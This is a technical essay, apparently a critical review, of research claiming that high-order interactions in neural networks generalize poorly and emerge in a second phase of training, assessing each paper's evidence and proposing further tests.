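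All of this evidence is correlational. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) comes closer to a causal test by training networks to favor low, middle or high orders. It uses multi-order interactions, which measure the average joint effect of a pair of variables when exactly m others are present. "High-order" there means that a pair's effect depends on a large context. The high-order networks reached training losses near zero but had the largest loss gaps. On one tabular dataset, their validation loss (the loss on held-out data) rose while their validation accuracy stayed low.

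The low-order networks had the smallest loss gaps but much higher training losses. A small gap is weak evidence of good generalization when a network fits its training data poorly, because a network that makes the same prediction for every input also has almost no gap. The high-order networks' poor validation accuracy is more informative, since it shows that pushing a network towards high orders can hurt its performance, at least on that dataset and with that method.

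### Decay and spindle shapes

The claim that higher-order interactions generalize worse is about proportions. Cheng and colleagues hypothesize more specifically that generalizable interactions follow a decay-shaped distribution across orders, while non-generalizable ones follow a spindle-shaped distribution. Unlike the simpler claim, this hypothesis predicts little non-generalizable strength at very high orders as well as at very low ones. They add that the positive and negative effects of non-generalizable interactions largely cancel.

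Their evidence from training comes from VGG-11, VGG-16 and AlexNet on images and BERT-Medium on film reviews. When the loss gap began to widen, the interactions had a decay-shaped distribution. The changes after that point had a spindle-shaped distribution. The authors took these later changes to be non-generalizable because of when they appeared. But Zhang, Lin and colleagues state that networks in this period learn generalizable and overfitted features at the same time, and that test accuracy is still rising. Some of the later interactions must therefore generalize, and timing alone isn't enough to identify them.

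Cheng and colleagues also deliberately produced non-generalizable effects in two experiments. In one, they added Gaussian noise to the parameters of a trained network and measured how each interaction changed. In the other, they instead perturbed the network's input by the fast gradient sign method, which moves every input value a small fixed distance in whichever direction raises the output. In both, the changes had a spindle-shaped distribution over orders and grew with the size of the perturbation.

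Random effects form a hump at the middle orders anyway, so the experiment with noisy parameters confirms only that adding noise produces interactions that look like random effects. This is evidence about overfitting only if overfitted interactions also behave like noise. Cheng and colleagues give a reason to think they do: a feature fitted to a few samples is useful on those samples and has haphazard side effects on the rest.

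If that is right, the spindle should appear mainly on samples other than the memorized ones. This is hard to reconcile with the paper on confusing samples, which shares three authors with this one and reports that complex, cancelling interactions emerge on only a few samples and that the others hardly change. Plotting the distributions separately for memorized, similar and unrelated images would show which account is more accurate.

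The August 2026 shares also allow a rough check on whether the unmatched interactions form a spindle. If 70% of the strength at order 1 has a match, 30% is unmatched, compared with 67% at order 6. Order 1 would then have more unmatched strength than order 6 in any network where its total strength is more than about 2.2 times that of order 6, as is the case for many decay-shaped distributions. Under the hypothesis, order 6 should have more, since noise spread evenly over all sets would put 21 times as much strength there as at order 1. The shape therefore depends on the total strength at each order, which a matching test can measure directly.

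### How much a good fit shows

Cheng and colleagues went on to separate the two kinds of interaction in real networks. They modelled the measured distribution as the sum of two curves with four adjustable parameters, and chose the parameters by least squares. The strength of the spindle part at order m is

β × (αn choose m),

where gamma functions extend the binomial coefficient to values of αn that aren't whole numbers. The parameter β sets the height of the curve. The parameter α stands for the fact that not all variables interact in a trained network, and lowering it moves the peak to lower orders.

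For the decay part, the researchers start from the interactions of the fully trained network, which has probably overfitted. They shrink the interactions' effects, more strongly at higher orders, and add them up within each order. The parameter δ controls the amount of shrinkage, and γ scales the result. The sum of the decay and spindle parts matched the measured distributions with small errors. When the researchers added more noise to a network or its input, the fitted spindle part grew and the decay part stayed about the same.

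With ten variables there are 20 numbers to match, a positive and a negative total at each order. Matching them with four parameters is not strong evidence, because neither curve has a fixed shape. The decay part takes its shape from the network under study. If δ is zero there is no shrinkage, and with γ = 1 and β = 0 the model reproduces the fully trained network's distribution exactly. It would then fit an overfitted network perfectly while counting all of its interactions as generalizable. The paper's stated setting, δ ≤ 0.001, doesn't exclude zero.

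The spindle part also doesn't have to be spindle-shaped. With ten variables and α = 0.5, its values at orders 1 to 5 rise and then fall, in proportion to 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1. With α = 0.2, they are proportional to 2 and 1 at the first two orders and zero after that. Any α below 0.3 gives a curve that is largest at order 1. So without firm limits on α and δ, a small error doesn't show that the fit has divided the interactions correctly.

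The noise experiments are better evidence, because the researchers knew what they had added and the fit assigned it to the correct part. It remains to be shown that the fit also assigns overfitted interactions to that part. Researchers could check this by training a reference model and comparing, at each order, the strength of the interactions that also appear in the reference model with the strength that the fit assigns to the decay part.

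The authors also acknowledge that their shapes describe a general trend, and that they cannot guarantee that every interaction in the decay part generalizes or that every one in the spindle part fails to. Even a perfect fit would not provide this guarantee, because the method divides only the total strength at each order. For example, it might attribute 60% of the strength at order 4 to the decay part, but it can't identify which order-4 interactions make up that 60%.

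### Confusing samples

Overfitting affects some samples more than others, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues studied which ones. They call a sample "confusing" for a network if high-order, cancelling interactions emerge on it once the network starts to overfit. In practice, they rank samples by the average order of their interactions, weighted by strength. For example, a sample whose interactions have a total strength of 3 at order 1 and 1 at order 5 has an average order of (3 × 1 + 1 × 5)/4 = 2.

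Confusing samples overlap only partly with hard samples (the samples with the highest loss during training). Some hard samples have few interactions of any order, which leaves the network with little evidence and low confidence. A network can also classify a confusing sample with high confidence if enough simple interactions remain after the complex ones cancel.

The researchers' main finding was that networks with similar accuracy had very different sets of confusing samples, even when they had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting parameters. They traced this to the low layers, which are nearest the input. In ResNet-56, an image classifier, they treated the first nine layers as the low layers and copied parameters into them from already trained networks. Two networks with the same low layers, trained on separate sets of 1,000 images, had more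 similar confusing samples than two networks with different low layers trained on the same images. Sharing just the first layer was enough to produce this similarity. Changing the upper layers' starting parameters or architecture made much less difference.

The way the researchers masked inputs may account for part of this result. They masked blocks of the feature map that the low layers produce, so two networks with the same low layers receive the same features, while networks with different low layers receive different ones. Some of the agreement could come from decomposing the same features rather than from any tendency to overfit the same images. Masking pixels instead would remove this difference between the networks' inputs.

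Calling a sample "confusing" also assumes what the group wants to show. Researchers identify a confusing sample by the order of its interactions and then infer that the network is relying on patterns that don't generalize. The label would be independent evidence only if the network also did worse on these samples by a measure that doesn't involve order, for example by misclassifying them more often than other test images of similar difficulty.

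If the finding about low layers holds up, it complicates the reference-model test. A target network and its reference model are trained on different images, but they also start from different random parameters unless researchers give them the same ones. Which images draw on high orders seems to depend more on the random start than on the training images. Part of the unmatched 67% of order-6 strength might therefore have been unmatched even if both networks had learned from the same images.

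### A rule that needs six inputs

All the datasets so far contain photographs, digits, sentences or tabular records. We can test whether high order is itself the problem by choosing a task whose correct rule is high-order. Suppose there are ten inputs, each present or absent with equal probability, and the right answer is 1 if inputs 1 to 6 are all present and 0 otherwise.

If a network has learned this rule exactly, the AND formula gives an effect of 1 for the set of those six inputs and 0 for every other set. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues list this among the basic properties of AND interactions. The order-6 interaction appears with the same sign in every test sample whose answer is 1, and any other accurate network has it too. It passes every test of generalization that the group has used, whereas a single-input effect in a network trained on this task would be an error.

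In a similar experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a five-layer network on all 1,024 combinations of ten binary inputs, with an AND of some of the inputs as the target. The network learned low-order targets directly. With a high-order target, it first learned various low-order interactions, then moved to higher orders, and later dropped the low-order ones it had learned by mistake. The researchers took this indirect learning process as a reason why high-order interactions generalize less well. But the network was trained on every possible input, so the experiment couldn't test generalization, and the mistaken interactions were the low-order ones. The experiment does show that high-order rules are harder to learn.

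One reason for the difficulty is a shortage of examples. Only one random sample in 64 contains all six inputs, whereas one in four contains both inputs of a two-input rule. A training set of 100 random samples has a 21% chance of containing no example with the answer 1. Something similar probably happens in photographs, where a particular combination of six details recurs much less often than a single detail. A network that learns such a combination has usually learned it from very few images, and few test images will contain it.

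In the artificial task we can remove this shortage by choosing more samples whose answer is 1. Any input absent from one of these samples cannot be part of the AND. After ten such samples, the chance that at least one of the four irrelevant inputs is present in all of them is about 0.4%. A learning algorithm restricted to AND rules could therefore identify the six inputs from about ten samples, even though the order is still 6. Ordinary network training is not restricted in this way and might need many more.

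The third premise therefore describes certain kinds of data rather than a general law about interaction order. It should hold where small combinations of inputs carry most of the information and large ones are rare, which seems to be true of the photographs and film reviews the group has studied. We shouldn't expect it to hold where the answer depends on many inputs at once, such as when a lock opens only for the right six-digit code.

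The regularity also depends on how researchers divide the input. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a small ball and a large ball in a picture, which people find equally simple. The large ball covers more pixels, so its pattern has a higher order. Patterns of order 6 in two datasets may therefore be quite different in complexity.

### Telling poor generalization from noise

The six-input rule also shows how badly noise can distort a matching test. Suppose two networks have both learned the rule, but each of their 1,024 outputs has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If outputs above 0.5 count as 1, both networks will classify almost every input correctly. A single-input effect is the difference between two outputs, so its error has a standard deviation of about 0.14. An order-6 effect combines 64 outputs, which raises the standard deviation to 0.8.

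The true order-6 effect is 1, so an error of 0.8 gives it different signs in the two networks about 19% of the time. The other 209 sets of order 6 have a true effect of zero, but noise gives them apparent effects with an average size of about 0.64. Together they would make up more than 99% of the strength at order 6. A matching test would correctly show that most order-6 strength in these networks is unreliable, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the networks had learned a pattern that fails on new data.

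The group's extraction method reduces this problem by favoring descriptions with few effects. Cheng and colleagues explain that it can also adjust each output by up to 2% of the average difference in output between fully masked and intact inputs. The errors in this example are five times this limit, so the adjustment could remove only part of them.

Researchers could measure how much of the decline is a failure to generalize by making three comparisons at each order. Repeating the extraction on one network would show how much disagreement the method itself creates. Comparing two networks trained on the same images from different random initializations would also capture the effect of initialization. Comparing two networks trained on different images would also capture the effect of the data, and only the disagreement added by the data is a failure to generalize.

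The published 32.75% match in order-6 interaction strength comes from networks trained on different images. Almost none of the mismatch would be due to the data if networks trained on the same images matched on 35%, but more than half would be if they matched on 70%.

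## Two phases of training: removal, then growth in order

The last premise of the group's argument is about when a network learns high-order interactions during training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues first reported the two-phase sequence in May 2024. An untrained network's interactions have the spindle-shaped distribution over orders that noise produces. In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions weaken and low-order ones strengthen, until almost only low-order interactions remain. In the second phase, the network learns interactions of gradually increasing order. The loss gap stays small during the first phase and widens during the second.

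Training first removes this initial noise, which the network did not learn. Some other accounts describe the opposite order, in which a network fits its data first and simplifies later.

The second phase both helps and harms the network, because useful and overfitted interactions appear together while test accuracy is still rising. Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe underfitting as a lack of generalizable interactions and overfitting as the presence of non-generalizable ones, so a network can underfit and overfit at the same time. Stopping training at the boundary between the phases would avoid most of the overfitting in this sense, but leave the network less accurate than it could have been.

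### The experiments

Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained LeNet, AlexNet and three VGG networks on the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and Tiny-ImageNet. They also trained two small BERT models on the SST-2 film reviews and DGCNN, a classifier for 3D point clouds, on the ShapeNet object dataset. Training lasted 512 epochs (passes through the training data) and used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters after each small batch of examples. All the networks showed the two phases.

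For images, the researchers divided the feature map of an early layer into an 8 × 8 grid and used ten random patches from the central 6 × 6 region as the variables. For MNIST, whose images are smaller, they used a 7 × 7 grid and its central 5 × 5 region. For each film review, the variables were ten random tokens, and for each 3D object, they were ten of 30 clusters of points.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with similar networks in the paper that derives the two phases from a mathematical model. They trained most networks for 256 epochs at a constant learning rate and averaged the interactions over 50 test samples. They applied the 3% salience threshold described earlier and, at each epoch, divided the strength at every order by the mean over all orders.

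To make overfitting easier to see, they gave random labels to 1% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5% in CUB-200. This probably enlarged the second phase on those datasets, but it can't be the phase's only cause, because the phase also appeared on Tiny-ImageNet, SST-2 and ShapeNet, where they added no random labels.

In the August 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues found the two phases again in a VGG-16 network trained on Tiny-ImageNet for 256 epochs. They used 200 validation images, one from each category, and a 2% threshold. They chose the ten blocks of the feature map with the strongest average activation instead of drawing patches at random. After eight epochs, most of the strength was at orders 1 and 2, and the medium and high orders grew later. Because the same group ran the test and used only one network, the result mainly shows that the pattern doesn't depend on choosing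 patches at random.

### A small part of the image

Only ten of the 64 patches in an 8 × 8 grid are masked. The other 54 stay visible in every sample, so the network may recognize the object even in the "fully masked" image. The interactions describe what the ten patches add to the rest. If the ten patches cover a bird's wing and tail but not its head, for example, the interactions describe what the wing and tail add when the head is already visible.

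Leaving patches in place also lowers the measured orders, as leaving words in the background of a prompt does. Suppose a network has an AND interaction among six of the 36 central patches. A random draw of ten patches includes one or two of the six 68% of the time, none of them 12% of the time, and all six only about once in 9,300 draws.

A six-patch pattern will therefore usually look like an interaction of order 1 or 2. A pattern would have to involve about 22 of the 36 central patches to appear at order 6 on average. A network with "only low-order interactions" at the end of the first phase may still have patterns of moderate complexity. The medium orders that appear later probably reflect responses that depend on more than half of the central region.

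The direction of the change is more reliable than the measured orders. If a network shifted from small patterns to large ones, the average measured order would rise even with a random sample of patches. But a measured order of 5 does not necessarily mean a pattern of five image parts.

### Removal or dilution

The salience threshold depends on the network's outputs, which vary much more after training than before it. Early interactions can therefore drop out of the measured distribution without changing.

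Suppose that in an untrained network all 1,023 AND effects have a size of 0.01 and random signs. The output would change by about 0.26 on average between the fully masked and intact inputs. The 3% threshold would be about 0.008, so every effect would count as salient. If the average change in output grew to 8 after a few epochs, the threshold would rise to 0.24. The original effects could be unchanged, but they would no longer count as salient because the threshold would be 24 times their size.

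Normalization causes a similar problem. The normalized strengths at orders 1 to 10 add up to 10, so one order can rise only if others fall. Suppose a network starts the second phase with a raw strength of 20 at order 1 and zero at every other order. If it then gains 10 more at order 1 and 10 at order 5, its normalized strength at order 1 falls from 10 to 7.5. The plot would show low-order interactions declining while the network was learning more of them.

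Ren, Zhang and colleagues normalize because outputs grow so much during training that the early epochs would otherwise be hard to compare with the later ones. This is reasonable for finding which orders dominate the output, since an effect of 0.01 hardly matters when the output varies by 8. But their plots can't show whether training removes the initial interactions or only adds much larger ones.

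Zhang, Lin and colleagues define their strengths without normalization, which avoids one of the two problems. They still count only salient interactions, and the later paper cites theirs as the source of its 3% threshold. To check whether the first phase removes interactions, researchers could plot the raw strength at each order with no threshold. If it does, the raw strength at the medium orders should fall from its starting value.

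### How far the phases line up with the loss gap

The papers present the timing of the two phases as evidence that the phases explain overfitting. Zhang, Lin and colleagues plotted the training and test losses and marked the epoch at which the gap between them began to grow. They took that epoch as the end of the first phase and the start of the second, so the gap necessarily starts to widen when the second phase begins.

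The result is still informative, because the interactions could have behaved differently before and after the mark. In most of the networks, almost only the lowest-order interactions remained just before the mark, and higher-order ones grew afterwards. This is evidence that networks have mostly low-order interactions around the time the gap opens, though showing that two independently measured turning points coincide would be stronger evidence.

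The published distributions also come from too few epochs to locate a turning point precisely. In the study of confusing samples, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues show one network at epochs 32, 64, 128 and 256. If the distribution is lowest at epoch 32 and higher at epoch 64, the turning point could have come at any time before epoch 64. They too use the loss gap to divide training into a "learning phase" and an "overfitting phase".

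The gap can also widen for reasons unrelated to order. Suppose a two-class network gives the right class log odds of 2 on every training image. On test images, the log odds are 2 in 90% of cases and −2 in the rest. The gap in cross-entropy loss is then 0.2. If further training only doubles every output, the gap grows to 0.4. The interactions all double as well, so neither the normalized distribution over orders nor the test accuracy changes. In a real network, part of the widening may come from such growing confidence.

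Order can also rise when a network cannot overfit because it has seen every possible input. This happened in the experiment described earlier, where a network trained on all 1,024 combinations of ten binary inputs moved from low orders to higher ones as it learned a high-order rule. Rising order alone therefore does not show overfitting, though it may be a good sign of it in networks trained on photographs.

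An independent test would set the boundary using only the interactions, not the test loss. The boundary could be the epoch at which the average order, weighted by strength, is lowest. Researchers would then use this epoch to predict when the gap would pass a level chosen in advance, such as 0.1. They would repeat the training with different amounts of data, because a network with fewer examples should start to overfit earlier. If the group is right, the two epochs should shift earlier or later together from run to run.

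The prediction would also have to beat a simpler one based on the epoch at which training accuracy reaches 90%. That epoch might predict the gap just as accurately, because many things change at about the time a network starts to fit its training data well. A run in which the network never sees the same example twice would also be useful, because hardly any gap could open. If the average order still fell and then rose in the usual way in that run, the second phase would be a normal part of learning and not specifically a result of overfitting.

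Such a test is practical for networks of this size. Ren, Zhang and colleagues report that computing all the interactions on one sample takes 35 to 40 seconds, so 50 samples take about half an hour. Measuring 50 samples at every fourth epoch of a 256-epoch run would take about 33 hours.

### A third phase

He and colleagues divided training into three phases in 2025. Instead of inferring generalization from order, they compared each network with a reference model trained on the test data. They tracked the ratio of generalizable to total interaction strength:

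H = (strength of salient interactions matched in the reference model) / (strength of all salient interactions).

Positive and negative effects both count by their absolute size. In an untrained network, few interactions have a match in the reference model, so H is low. H rises during the first phase as the noise disappears and the network learns low-order interactions that the reference model shares.

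In the second phase, the network learns interactions of both low and higher orders, but a falling share of the new ones generalize. Training and test loss both still fall, but training loss falls faster. By the third phase, the network has learned nearly all the low-order interactions it will learn, and it adds only high-order ones, few of which have a match. Training loss continues to fall while test loss stays level or rises.

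Adding a third phase thus splits the original second phase into a part with both benefits and drawbacks, followed by one with almost only drawbacks. This fits the earlier observation that test accuracy still rises after the loss gap begins to widen, which is hard to see when both parts are treated as a single "overfitting phase".

Because the ratio H averages old and new interactions, it does not mark the boundary between these two parts very clearly, as the illustrative numbers below show.

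| End of phase | Total strength | Generalizable strength | H | Generalizable share of the net increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | |
| Second | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 40% |
| Third | 26 | 11.5 | 0.44 | 8% |

H falls by a similar amount in the second and third phases, but generalizable strength grows by 4 in the second and by only 0.5 in the third. The last column separates the phases much better than H does, and researchers can calculate it from the same measurements.

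H also depends partly on how interactions are distributed over orders. Chance matches are far more common at order 1 than at order 5, so H would tend to rise whenever a network moved towards low orders, even if it learned nothing that the reference model shared. Tracking the matched share separately at each order would avoid this. For example, if the share at order 3 fell during training, that would mean late order-3 interactions generalize worse than early ones, which order alone cannot explain.

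He and colleagues report the three phases in most networks and acknowledge that the cause remains unproven. They also write that they tested no model with more than a billion parameters, which conflicts with their experiments on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1-8B.

They propose using the onset of overfitting as a principled point for early stopping. The start of the third phase would be a better stopping point than the start of the second, because the network is still gaining useful interactions in between. Either choice requires training a second network on held-out data. Measuring the first network's loss on that data after each epoch takes less compute and tracks generalization directly. Computing interactions would be worth the extra compute if they revealed something the overall loss can't, such as which samples the network has begun to overfit.

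### When a network starts to overfit one sample

Zhang, Lin and colleagues argue that a network starts overfitting different training samples at different times. It might still use simple interactions on one image after high-order ones have appeared on another. Ren, Zhang and colleagues suggest tracking the high-order interactions for each training sample and treating a rise as a warning of overfitting. Developers could then remove that sample from training, or stop early on a few hard samples.

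The average distributions in these papers can't show whether the second phase starts at different times for different samples. If the average strength at order 5 is 1 across 50 images, every image might have a strength of 1, or five might have a strength of 10 and the rest none. All 50 images would have entered the second phase if the strength were spread evenly, but only five would have if it were concentrated.

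Zhang, Cheng and colleagues favor the second picture, in which high-order, cancelling interactions emerge on only a few samples. As evidence, they compare hard and easy samples after 50 epochs. To get clearly hard samples, they relabelled three images from each of nine classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 as the remaining class. The hard samples had many high-order interactions, while the easy ones had mostly low-order ones.

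This compares different images at one time, so it shows that samples differ but not when the difference arose. The researchers also studied the phases with ordinary training, but used adversarial training for their other experiments, including this one. In adversarial training, a network learns from images slightly altered to mislead it. Following the same images through one ordinary training run would be better evidence of when onset occurs.

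Researchers could also test whether a rise in order on a sample means that the network has memorized it. They could train several networks with a particular image and several without it. If confidence in the image's label is much lower in the networks trained without it, the other networks had relied on memorizing it. If a rise in order does indicate memorization, the images whose order rises earliest should show the largest drop in confidence.

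At 35 to 40 seconds per image, following all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images one after another would take about 22 days for a single epoch. In practice, developers would need a signal that is faster to compute, such as an unusually high loss, to decide which images to examine. They could then miss confusing samples that the network classifies with high confidence and therefore low loss.

### Learning and forgetting single interactions

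A distribution over orders gives only the total interaction strength at each order. The total at order 5 could rise because the network keeps adding interactions or because it replaces weak ones with stronger ones. In *Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tracked individual interactions to see which persist.

The researchers collected the features that a layer near the middle of the network produced at different epochs, and used principal component analysis to find the ten directions in which these features varied most. They used each feature's components along those directions as the variables, instead of image patches or words. This gave them the same variables at every epoch and fewer strong interactions to follow. Keeping only the ten components lost little information on the image networks they checked, changing accuracy by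 at most one percentage point.

They sorted the interactions into five groups by how the effects changed over training:

- Reliable interactions grow fairly steadily throughout.
- Withdrawn interactions start near zero, grow, and then shrink again.
- Forgotten interactions are sizeable at the start and shrink towards zero.
- Betraying interactions change sign, so that an effect that first favored a category later counts against it.
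- Fluctuating interactions keep oscillating around zero.

For each sample, the researchers selected the 100 interactions that reached the greatest strength at any point in training. The table shows how many fell into each group on average.

| Network and data | Reliable | Forgotten | Withdrawn | Betraying | Fluctuating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 28.4 | 6.0 | 26.4 | 26.6 | 12.6 |
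| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 33.4 | 16.6 | 26.2 | 17.8 | 6.0 |
| VGG-11, MNIST | 44.2 | 5.8 | 21.4 | 20.8 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 49.6 | 18.0 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 4.0 | 20.4 | 39.0 | 20.4 | 16.2 |
| Convolutional network, SST-2 | 33.6 | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.8 | 38.8 |

"Removal, then growth" may describe the totals correctly, but networks also discard many interactions that they learned during training. On Tiny ImageNet, 39 of the 100 strongest interactions grew and then shrank again. If training only removed noise and then added interactions, nearly all interactions would be forgotten or reliable. Those two groups together never reach 70%, and on Tiny ImageNet they account for less than a quarter.

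The forgotten group corresponds most closely to the removal in the first phase. It makes up 16.6% to 20.4% of the strongest interactions in the three ResNets, which shows that some large initial effects shrink. The smaller counts in the other networks are harder to interpret because the researchers selected interactions by their peak strength. This would have excluded weak initial noise in a network whose later interactions were much stronger.

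Ren, Zheng and colleagues also found that high-order interactions were usually withdrawn or fluctuating. Here, an interaction's order is the number of principal components it contains. One component can depend on the whole image, so the result doesn't directly apply to interactions between patches.

If it does hold for patches, it may be another reason why high-order interactions rarely match those of a reference model. A network whose order-5 interactions change from one epoch to the next would share few of them with a second network, even if both had trained on the same images. Researchers could test for this turnover by comparing one network's interactions at epochs 250 and 256. A constant learning rate would make turnover more likely, because the parameters keep changing by large steps until the end of training. Lowering the rate towards the end might therefore make the remaining high-order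 interactions more stable and raise their match rate without changing the data.

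## The mathematical model of the two phases

Ren, Zhang and colleagues present their 2024 paper as a proof of the two-phase dynamics, but they solve a regression problem that stands in for training. The network has to reproduce the interactions it will have once trained, while noise that decreases during training disturbs them. The noise disturbs high-order interactions most, so they appear last. The idea developed from two 2023 papers on noise and learning difficulty.

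### Why noise disturbs high orders most

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, calculated how much an AND effect changes when small random noise is added to the input. In the simplest approximation, the effect is a product with one factor for each variable in its set, so every extra variable adds another source of variation. Relative to the square of the effect, the variance at order k is

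(1 + (σ/τ)²)^k − 1,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and τ is the distance between a variable's real value and its baseline.

The paper describes this growth as exponential, but for small noise it is close to linear. If σ is a tenth of τ, the relative variance is 0.010 at order 1, 0.051 at order 5 and 0.105 at order 10. The derivation requires small noise because it ignores the chance that a perturbation exceeds τ. The paper also covers more complicated terms in the approximation, which can grow faster. But its extension from single terms to whole interactions is informal and relies on the remark that the terms' coefficients are "usually chaotic".

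The measurements are more convincing than the formula. In *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to training samples and measured how much the interactions varied. They tested AlexNet, VGG-11 and two ResNets on photographs, and simpler networks on census and television news data. In all of them, the variance rose roughly exponentially with order, and the average effect shrank relative to its standard deviation.

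Both papers then argue that a network has trouble learning unstable patterns. Ren, Deng and colleagues treat learning on one sample as a regression in which many noisy patterns can contribute to the correct output. Any combination with the right total would work if there were no noise, but with noise the best solution gives each pattern a weight proportional to its mean divided by its variance, so it relies on the steadiest patterns. If σ is a tenth of τ, the formula above gives an order-5 pattern about a fifth of the weight of an order-1 pattern.

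This result requires the patterns to vary independently. The stated justification, that two sets usually overlap little, is wrong for medium orders when there are only ten variables. Two random sets of five variables share at least one variable in 251 cases out of 252, and noise in a shared variable disturbs both patterns.

### Networks with uncertain weights

Ren, Deng and colleagues wanted to explain Bayesian neural networks, in which each weight is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. A prediction is the average output of several networks drawn from these distributions. For their analysis, the researchers replaced the uncertain weights with noise in the input and early-layer features. This substitution worked well in their tests. By a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the substitute's last-layer features were 0.06 to 0.16 from those of the Bayesian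 network, compared with 4.5 to 21.4 for a simple Gaussian baseline.

They then compared the strength of interactions in Bayesian and ordinary networks in three ways. They removed weight uncertainty from a trained Bayesian network, added it to a trained ordinary network, and trained one network of each kind to the same training accuracy. High-order interactions were weaker in the Bayesian network in all three comparisons.

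The first two comparisons change the noise in a network that has already been trained, so only the third is about learning. But the Bayesian output in the third is an average over ten sampled networks, and averaging ten independent fluctuations shrinks them by a factor of about three. High-order effects fluctuate most, so they would look weaker even if each sampled network had learned them as strongly as the ordinary one. Measuring the interactions in each sampled network separately would avoid this problem.

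The paper also notes that a Bayesian network can still learn complex patterns if the task requires them, by reducing the uncertainty of its weights. The 2024 model applies much the same idea to ordinary training, with noise that falls over time. Ordinary networks have no explicit weight distributions, so the noise has to be an assumption.

### Training as a regression

The 2024 model starts by assuming that the output on each masked sample contains independent noise with variance σ². (This σ² is not the input noise of the earlier formula.) By the earlier lemma, an AND effect of order k then has variance 2^k·σ², which is 2σ² at order 1 and 1,024σ² at order 10.

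The derivation then has three steps.

1. Write the network's output on a masked sample as a sum of weights w_T, one for each set T, multiplied by triggers. The weight is the AND effect of the set. The trigger is 1 if all the variables in T are present and 0 otherwise.
2. Take the finished network's outputs on all 2^n masked samples as the targets. The task is to find the weights that minimize the average squared error. Without noise, the solution is w*, the list of effects in the finished network.
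3. Add random noise to every trigger, with variance 2^k·σ² for a set of order k. A trigger that should be 1 might now be 0.8 or 1.3.

The noise changes the best solution because a large weight magnifies the noise in its trigger. On average, the squared error grows by w_T²·2^k·σ² for each set. The regression therefore has to balance reproducing the targets against keeping the weights small, especially at high orders. Statisticians call this ridge regression. Its solution is

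ŵ = (JᵀJ + 2ⁿ diag(c))⁻¹ JᵀJ w*.

J is the matrix of noise-free triggers, with one row per masked sample and one column per set, and c lists the noise variances. The matrix contains only zeros and ones and is the same for every network and input. When σ² is zero, ŵ equals w*.

A simplified version shows how the shrinkage works. Each diagonal entry of JᵀJ counts the masked samples that trigger a given set, which is 2^(n−k) for a set of order k. The noise term for the same set is 2^(n+k)·σ². If we ignore the off-diagonal entries, which record how often two sets are triggered together, an effect of order k is multiplied by

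2^(n−k) / (2^(n−k) + 2^(n+k)·σ²) = 1 / (1 + 4^k·σ²).

At σ² = 0.01, this factor is 0.96 at order 1, 0.61 at order 3 and 0.09 at order 5. Higher orders are suppressed less when the noise is lower, and at σ² = 0.0001 the order-5 factor rises to 0.91.

This simplification of the theorem omits large terms. The table compares it with the full formula for ten variables, showing the share of an interaction's final effect that remains under each.

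| Order | Simplified, σ² = 0.01 | Full, σ² = 0.01 | Simplified, σ² = 0.0001 | Full, σ² = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

The pattern is the same, but the full formula shrinks every effect more, because overlapping interactions can take over part of one another's work.

### Simple stand-ins for complex patterns

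A case with two variables shows what this takeover looks like. Suppose the finished network has a single interaction, an AND effect of 1 for the pair, and neither variable has an effect alone. The full formula gives these solutions as the noise falls:

| σ² | Effect of each variable alone | Effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
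| 0 | 0 | 1 |

At σ² = 0.1, the two single effects add up to 0.42, more than the pair's 0.23, although the finished network has no single effects. The single effects substitute for the pair's effect while noise penalizes it too heavily, and they shrink to zero as the noise falls further.

The model therefore accounts for Zhou and colleagues' observation that a network trained on a high-order rule first learned low-order interactions and later dropped them. It may also explain some of the interactions that grew and then shrank, which Ren, Zheng and colleagues classed as withdrawn. If so, many of the withdrawn interactions should be subsets of higher-order interactions that grow while the subsets shrink. Researchers could check this with effects they have already computed.

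Stand-ins also complicate the group's interpretation of the second phase. A network with mostly low-order interactions at the start of that phase may not have learned simple rules that generalize. It could have learned a rough approximation of a complex rule, in which case the later rise in interaction order would be an improvement.

### What the authors prove and what they assume

The regression solution follows from the assumptions as a theorem. The paper also proves that the triggers on masked samples are always 0 or 1, and that all sets of the same order are equally sensitive to the final interactions. The most important statement for the second phase, however, is a proposition that low orders are always more sensitive than high ones, and that their advantage shrinks steadily as the noise falls.

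The appendix proves the theorems and lemmas but not this proposition, which rests on curves computed for several numbers of variables. The two extremes of noise are easy to check by hand. When the noise is close to zero, an interaction of order k loses a share of about 2^n·4^k·σ², which rises with order. When the noise is very large, each order is about 3.2 times as sensitive as the next. Between these extremes, the numerical evidence is reasonable support for the numbers of variables tested, and the group mostly uses ten, but it isn't a general proof.

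"Sensitivity" means the norm of the row of coefficients that turns the final interactions into one interaction at a given noise level. A larger norm gives a stronger effect on average if the final interactions are random and equally strong at every order. In a real network they are neither, so even a full proof of the proposition would not show how a particular network's distribution changes.

The assumptions about noise are harder to defend. The model treats the noises on different triggers as independent, but the paper's own lemma implies that they are correlated, because the effects are sums that share outputs. When one set is another set plus one variable, the noises in their effects have a correlation of −0.71. This probably matters little for the main conclusion, because high-order patterns still shrink the most when the regression includes these correlations.

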